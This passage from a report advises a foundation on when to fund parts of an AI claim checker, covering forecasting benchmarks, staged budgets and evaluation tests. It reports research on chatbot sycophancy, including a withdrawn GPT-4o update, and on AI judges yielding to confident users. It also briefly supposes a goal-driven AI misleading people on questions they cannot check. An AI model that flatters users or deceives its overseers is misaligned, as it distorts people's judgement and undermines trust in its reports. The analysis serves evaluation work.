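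That shows the loop can work in a group of language models. It is weaker evidence about people, because the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, the authority had only their opinions to go on, and nobody in the simulation could go and look at the bridge.

To get evidence from real users, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations from a website that offered access to ChatGPT's models. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If new models learn from recent users and then influence them, variety should start falling faster when a new model replaces an old one.

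On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three model changes that could be tested. But over the whole period, variety on these subjects fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a separate analysis of the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after model changes, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Something else may have changed on the same dates, such as the new model's strengths, and therefore what people used it for. The measure also captures what people wrote about, not what they concluded. Two users who ask about abortion from opposite sides score as similar, and a user who loses interest in politics makes the data less varied without adopting anyone's beliefs.

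In the hidden persuasion experiment, eight weeks of covert argument barely moved opinions, which is another reason to doubt a strong effect over a short period. But the experiment tested an occasional push on one issue, while the loop could work through thousands of small agreements over several years. The Community Notes team has deliberately built a similar loop, in which it trains its AI writer on notes that raters liked and the same community then rates what the AI writes. Unlike the simulated people, those raters can open the sources and reject a note.

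AI companies could test the loop directly. Whenever they release a new model, they could keep some randomly chosen users on the old one for a few months and compare how the two groups' opinions change.

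## Choose what to build first and what to leave until later

The foundation can decide separately when to build each part of the claim checker. Waiting makes some parts much cheaper and has no effect on the cost of others. A few things, such as a record of how editors reached a verdict this spring, will be impossible to get later.

### How the bottleneck moves

In their 2026 article for Forethought, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden explain why funding priorities should change over time. In 2024, the quality of base models was the main limit on these tools. By 2026, existing models could probably run many useful tools that nobody had built, so a lack of development effort limited progress more than model quality did. Once AI agents do most of that development, the main limits are more likely to be computing power, public trust and ground truth.

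In forecasting, the advantage has already shifted from having a better model to doing better development work. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that scaffolding, the software built around a model, began to distinguish the better bots only in autumn 2025, when 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered a survey were using a frontier model.

Editors, checked data, licences and winning users make up 60% of the cost in the foundation's budget today. In the central forecast, their share rises to 81% after two years because the other costs fall while theirs stay the same.

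The foundation should fund early only the things that will be scarce later and that take time money can't shorten. If a newsroom needs to see six months of good results before it trusts a checker, it will still need six months in 2028, however much the foundation pays. Computing may also be scarce in 2028, but buying it now wouldn't help because it can't be stored.

### What lasts and what goes out of date

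| Investment | What waiting does to the price | How long it stays useful | When to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims checked by people | Very little | Years for settled facts, months for current politics | Now, with yearly renewal |
| Records of work in progress | Makes them unobtainable | Years | Now |
| Benchmarks | Very little | Until models master them or train on them | Now, with yearly renewal |
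| Relationships with users | Nothing | As long as the trust and the staff last | Now |
| Audit methods | Very little | Through many models, if they test behaviour | Now |
| Scaffolding for one model | Lowers it as agents improve | Often only until the next model | Only what a pilot needs |
| Heavy computation | Lowers it several-fold a year | One use | Later |

Records of work in progress are the easiest to overlook. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden suggest that anyone who hopes to automate a kind of research could start recording researchers' internal discussions. A claim-checking team could likewise record its arguments about verdicts, to capture what the published verdicts leave out, such as which source changed an editor's mind. The editors would have to agree to the recording, and some would probably speak less freely.

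The web pages behind each verdict need saving too, because publishers edit them. Forecasting researchers have this problem with past-casting, or testing a model on events that have already happened but it hasn't read about. Finnveden says it is surprisingly hard to tell when a web page took its present form. Telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome is no substitute, since one study cited in *AI forecasting in 2026* found that this left a 52% gap in Brier scores. The cleanest solution is to train a model on its data in date order, but the developer must commit to this before an expensive training run, so Finnveden wants small trials early.

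A benchmark can cost much less than the tools it measures. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) offers bot makers about $175,000 a year in prizes, through a $50,000 tournament every four months and a $1,000 tournament every two weeks. That excludes staff costs, but the prizes attract dozens of teams that pay for their own development. The human forecasts that a benchmark uses for comparison go out of date, as ForecastBench's 2024 forecasts have.

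The case for waiting is clearest for tools that need heavy computation. Forethought's *Design Sketches* describes software that highlights misleading rhetoric as people read. Someone who reads 30 pages an hour, at 20 sentences a page, reads 600 sentences an hour. Five model calls per sentence, at 1,000 tokens each, would use 3 million tokens, which would cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars. If an hour of reading costs $30 today and the price falls fivefold each year, it will cost $1.20 in two years.

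Writers can already afford the same software. Checking a four-page article once would cost $4, or 0.04 cents per reader if 10,000 people read it. Forethought suggests starting with a plug-in for authors, or a button that checks whether a cited paper supports a claim. It also estimates that writing notes on social media posts would cost 1 to 10 cents a post, based on a very rough guess of 1,000 tokens.

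More computation does not always improve accuracy, and a builder can get most of the benefit of combining models by averaging a few good ones. Metaculus reports that in the spring 2026 tournament, the best bot trailed the professionals by 4.51 points per question, and combining two to ten of the best bots cut the gap to about 2. In the summer tournament, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08 points, while the best ten almost matched the professionals.

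Some early engineering will outlast the current models, but it tends to be dull. One successful bot maker lost 80 points on a single question because of a units mistake, and about 150 points by missing ten questions. Checks for units, dates and failed requests will still be useful when the base model changes, while long instructions that correct one model's habits probably won't be.

### Forecasting, misinformation tracking and conceptual research

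The table shows how the priorities differ between three of the tools that Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden discuss.

| | Forecasting | Misinformation tracking | Conceptual research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Good for short-range questions | Good for figures and quotations, poor for "misleading" | Very little |
| Market appetite | Strong | Weak for local and disputed claims | Hard to predict |
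| Risk of lock-in | Low, because users can compare track records | High | High if people adopt a tool because it is satisfying |
| Pay for first | Dated archives and tests of conditional forecasts | Checked claims, an audit trail and a few varied users | Ways to tell whether a tool helps |
| Leave until later | Another general forecasting bot | Coverage of the whole internet | Wide release |

Traders already pay for good forecasts, so a charity should look for what they neglect, such as tests of causal forecasts. If crime rises after a city cuts its police budget, nobody can rerun the year with the old budget to see whether the cut was the cause. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is getting around this with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see directly what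 it caused. Success in a game may not carry over to city budgets, but the test would at least show whether an AI system can tell a cause from a coincidence.

The case for building misinformation trackers early depends on who can build a convincing one. Today that takes editorial judgement and expert knowledge, which Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think responsible organisations tend to have more of. As the work is automated, computing power becomes the main requirement, and irresponsible organisations can buy it just as easily. They conclude that it may be urgent to start building these tools and getting people to use them. The argument is stronger for building a track record than for writing software, because a well-funded propagandist will soon be able to match the software but can't buy three years of dated, checked verdicts.

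Conceptual research has the least to test against. Long-range forecasting has a similar problem, and Finnveden proposes a partial solution. Researchers would use questions that are settled within a year to learn which kinds of argument lead people to the right answers, then rely on the same kinds where no answer is available. He wants the lessons to be understandable to people. "Arguments from analogy work badly" might hold for a question about the next century, but nobody could tell whether an unintelligible prompt of 100,000 words would still work. Even the understandable lessons might not carry over to philosophy, where people disagree about what a right answer would be.

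### When people prefer the wrong answer

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden call it epistemic misalignment when a tool steers people's beliefs away from the truth without anyone noticing. This can happen without bad intentions, through Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A builder who can't measure truth measures something close to it, such as whether users found an answer helpful, and improves the tool until the score goes up. This works as long as the answers users find helpful are usually true. Eventually the easiest way to raise the score is to make answers more pleasing, and the builder can't tell from the score that anything has changed.

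Flattery from chatbots shows how this happens. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is to blame for a quarrel. Readers had blamed the writer in every post chosen, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

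The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, who either talked to an AI about a quarrel or read a reply about one. Flattering replies made participants 25% to 62% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% to 28% less willing to make amends. Participants still rated those replies as better and trusted the model more. They also judged the flattering and unflattering versions equally objective, according to Stanford University (2026). Telling them whether a person or an AI had written the reply made no detectable difference.

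The experiments show that user ratings can favour the version that distorts people's judgement. However, the experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised, and a Reddit vote can be wrong about a quarrel.

AI companies' own tests can also miss the problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes a GPT-4o update that the company released and later withdrew. Before the release, the company's tests generally looked good and a small group of users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

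Standard benchmarks can miss a loss of accuracy too. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers trained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks such as giving medical advice, while their scores on standard benchmarks held steady.

Asking people to judge the answers carefully doesn't always help either. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) were more satisfied with answers that went into depth and cited many references, even when the content was questionable. This is a serious concern for a claim checker, because it gives a verdict followed by a list of sources.

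Forecasters can catch this kind of mistake because they can check their forecasts against what happened. Metaculus tuned a prompt to bring its forecasts closer to those of the site's human community. In the next live tournament, the tuned prompt scored worse than the original, with 2.76 points per question compared to 4.71. Without those outcomes, Metaculus would have kept the worse prompt and believed it was an improvement.

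The foundation should therefore test its checker against independent answers before releasing it widely. A wide release would bring in thousands of ratings, which would look like strong evidence of quality even if they mainly measured how much users liked the verdicts. By then, users might also object to a blunter version.

Three tests would help:

- Editors check claims without seeing the tool's verdict, so its explanation can't persuade them.
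- Staff swap the party or politician in a claim, leave the evidence equally strong, and see whether the verdict changes. Forethought calls these flip tests.
- Staff plant wrong verdicts with convincing explanations among the real ones, in a private test, and count how many the editors catch.

The last of these also gives an estimate of the real error rate. If editors catch 20 of 50 planted errors (40%) and correctly reject 4% of the tool's own verdicts, the true error rate is about 4% ÷ 0.4, or 10%. The estimate is too low if the tool's own mistakes are harder to spot than the planted ones.

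### Using one tool to build or judge the next

Early tools influence later ones because builders reuse what they produce. A 2027 checker might train on the 2026 checker's verdicts, or an AI judge might grade both. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden ask whether errors would shrink or build up as this process continues. A simple model shows what the answer depends on. If e is the error rate of one version, h is the share of those errors that the next version keeps, and u is the rate of new errors, then

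$$e_{\text{next}} = h\,e + u$$

If h is below 1, the error rate approaches u / (1 − h) after many versions. Suppose the 2026 checker is wrong 10% of the time, and each new version removes half of the old errors (h = 0.5) and adds 2 percentage points of new ones (u = 2%). The error rate falls to 7%, then 5.5%, and eventually about 4%. If each version removes only a tenth of the old errors (h = 0.9) and adds as many new ones as before, the rate rises to 11%, then 11.9%, and eventually about 20%.

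If the builder uses the old checker to grade the new one, any errors they share will count as correct answers. The builder needs an outside set of answers to find out whether h is 0.5 or 0.9, so the human-checked claims become more valuable with each version. The danger would be greater if an AI system had goals of its own, since it could mislead people on the questions they can't check.

AI judges can still save editors a lot of time. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models corrected the most errors when they compared two answers as neutral judges. When a user objected in a casual, confident tone, the models usually gave in, even if their first answer had been right. A builder who uses an AI judge should therefore show it both answers without revealing a preference, then have people check a sample of its decisions.

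Some proponents hope these tools will also limit their own harm. Builders could use a good forecasting tool to predict whether developing it further would do more good than harm, and stop if the forecast was unfavorable. But they would need to know the tool was good before relying on its forecast, and a flawed tool might well produce too favorable a forecast about itself.

The advice is useful only if a bad tool would give different advice from a good one. Suppose the foundation thinks there is a 60% chance its tool is good. A good tool would recommend continuing 90% of the time, and a bad one 70%. If the tool recommends continuing, that chance rises only to 66%. If the tool instead passes an outside test that good tools pass 90% of the time and bad ones 20%, the chance rises to 87%.

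Whether to continue is also hard for today's forecasters to judge, because they must compare what would happen with and without more funding and predict how fast AI will improve. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous unsolved mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and it has since solved one. A builder can still ask the tool for predictions that people can soon check, such as how many newsrooms will be using it in six months, and give its advice more weight if those predictions prove accurate.

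### Keep records that outsiders can check

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden want outsiders to be able to examine how a tool works and how it behaves, so that there is a record when people disagree about which tools deserve trust. They hope this would also discourage people from building misleading tools.

For each verdict, the foundation could save the exact claim, the date, the model version, the pages it retrieved, the stated probability and any later correction. This costs little if the software saves these records from the first day. A critic who suspects bias could then count how often the checker ruled against each party and check the evidence. Forethought's *Design Sketches* suggests that an open method might even help an organisation that rates public figures if it gets sued.

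The checker could inherit a bias from its base model, even if its editors are careful. When a reader raised this worry, Forethought replied that distrust of the models may still hold back some applications. It suggested testing models for what it calls epistemic virtues, for example by checking whether they flatter users, favour their own maker or state probabilities that match how often events happen. These tests could support many tools, so they are worth funding before any particular tool.

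If the foundation publishes all its test claims, companies may train on them, intentionally or not, so it should keep some private and replace them regularly. Most people won't look at the records. Forethought expects the same of public rankings of AI models and would design them for journalists and others who want the details.

### A staged plan for the $2 million

The local checker with published accuracy tests seemed likely to gain the most time, so the plan covers that version. All of the plan's amounts and thresholds are invented to show how to make the stages depend on evidence.

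| Stage | Months | Most it can spend | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 1–4 | $150,000 | Check 1,000 local claims by hand and try plain models on them |
| Pilot | 5–10 | $350,000 | Run a simple checker in three newsrooms |
| Expansion | 11–16 | $900,000 | License archives, add newsrooms and launch publicly |
| Reserve | After 16 | $600,000 | Add social media posts or another language |

In the first stage, two editors with different political views check every claim separately. If each check takes an hour and editors earn $50 an hour, this costs $100,000. A third editor settles the disagreements, which adds $10,000 if there are 200 of them. The remaining $40,000 pays for saving the sources, running the models and talking to newsrooms. The foundation keeps 300 of the claims private for later tests.

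If the two editors agree on at least 80% of the claims, the pilot goes ahead. If they agree on 70% to 80%, it goes ahead only for figures and quotations, which are easier to settle. If they agree on less than 70% even after rewriting their rules, the foundation should publish the claims and stop, because it can't test verdicts that its own editors can't agree on.

The pilot's software should be simple, with a replaceable base model. The prompts stay short, and the claims, corrections and records are kept in ordinary files that any model can use. Every three months, staff run the private test on at least one model from another company. In Tewari's calculations, a pilot was better than deploying immediately only when the tool could incorporate little of the later progress in AI, so a very adaptable checker might justify a shorter pilot.

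The foundation should write down what would justify expansion before the pilot starts. By the end of month 10:

- Accuracy: the checker matches the editors' final answers on at least 85% of the 300 private claims, and beats a plain model with a short prompt by at least 5 points.
- Price: the cheapest model that passes costs no more than 10 cents a claim. Starting from 20 cents, this requires prices to fall only about 2.3-fold a year.
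- Use by people who disagree: at least two newsrooms whose readers have different politics still use the checker every week without encouragement, and at least 60% of left-leaning and 60% of right-leaning readers find its verdicts helpful.

The accuracy standard is close to what a person can do. If the first two editors agree on 80% of the claims, and the third sides with each of them equally often on the rest, each of the first two matches the final answers 90% of the time. The 5-point lead is about the smallest that can be reliably distinguished from luck with 300 claims, assuming that only one tool is right on about 15% of them. With 100 claims, the lead would need to be nearly 8 points.

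If price is the only problem, the foundation can expand with the most valuable claims first and leave social media until later. If the tool's lead over a plain model is between 2 and 5 points, the foundation can extend the pilot once, for three months. It should stop developing the software if the lead is under 2 points or fewer than two newsrooms still use it. If a free rival passes the same test at any stage, the foundation should spend its money on auditing that rival instead.

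The public service, planned for month 16, should not launch until someone has promised to pay its running costs for at least two years. Without that promise, it could lose a funder's support after launch, as Full Fact lost Google's.

Building in stages delays the launch by four months, because a foundation that committed everything at once could launch in month 12. If the service is worth $1 million a year, the delay costs users $333,000. Falling prices offset up to $159,000 of that, leaving a net loss of about $174,000. In exchange, the foundation can keep $1.5 million if the pilot fails. Building in stages is therefore worthwhile if the pilot has more than roughly a 10% chance of revealing a failure. For comparison, nearly half of the pioneers in Golder and Tellis's study failed.

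### Four ways to get the timing wrong

The foundation can run a pilot for six months and learn nothing from it. This is likely if nobody can name a result that would have changed the plan, or if friends of the project run all the newsrooms. The staff should write down their predictions in the first week. If every prediction comes true, they either knew the answers already or asked questions that were too easy.

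A tool's growing dependence on one model is harder to notice, because each small adjustment improves the tool. Warning signs include staff repeatedly putting off a test of the newest model, a score that drops sharply when they try it, and a growing list of instructions that only make sense to someone who knows the current model's quirks.

People who wait too long usually have a good reason for each delay. A better model is nearly always a few months away, so that alone can't justify waiting again. The foundation should be suspicious if the price reaches its target and someone then proposes a lower one, or if the reason for waiting changes at every meeting. If the board sets a dated trigger, it must either act on that date or explain in writing what it has learned since setting it.

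The last danger is that use grows faster than accuracy improves. Suppose the checker goes from 10,000 claims a month to 100,000, while its error rate falls from 15% to 10%. The staff would see a better tool, but the number of wrong verdicts would rise from 1,500 a month to 10,000. A fall in complaints alone should not reassure the team, because people who trust a tool more check it less. If the team reports user numbers every week but hasn't run the private test for months, it should stop adding users until it runs the test again.

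### Who should build the tools

The organisations with the most computing power often have the wrong incentives. An AI company can give a claim checker its best model and thousands of agents, but it also wants people to keep using its products. Cheng and colleagues point out that developers have little reason to reduce flattery when users prefer it. A charity can risk annoying its users with an unwelcome verdict, but it may not be able to afford the best tool.

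Finnveden wanted some of the work to happen inside AI companies, because their staff will make important decisions and need good advice, and because outside projects could fall behind if the companies keep their strongest models to themselves. He also suggested that outside projects consult the companies, so that the companies would be interested in taking over the work if outsiders could no longer compete. He expected governments to be harder to work with and preferred to help them once the tools had improved, though he held that view weakly. If a tool became powerful enough to give its users a political advantage, he would want opposition parties to get it at about the same time as the government.

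Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden suggest a compromise in which organisations with good incentives but little money focus on publicly testing everyone's tools. This is probably cheaper than building a rival tool, and it gives rich companies a reason to improve theirs. The foundation's $2 million would pay for more than 11 years of prizes on the scale of Metaculus's, or for a very small share of one AI company's computing.

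The arrangement works only if the tester is independent. For the local checker, an AI company could supply the model and computing at a discount, while the foundation owns the claims used for testing, the rules for verdicts and the records. Their contract should allow the foundation to publish bad results without the company's permission and to change models without losing its data.
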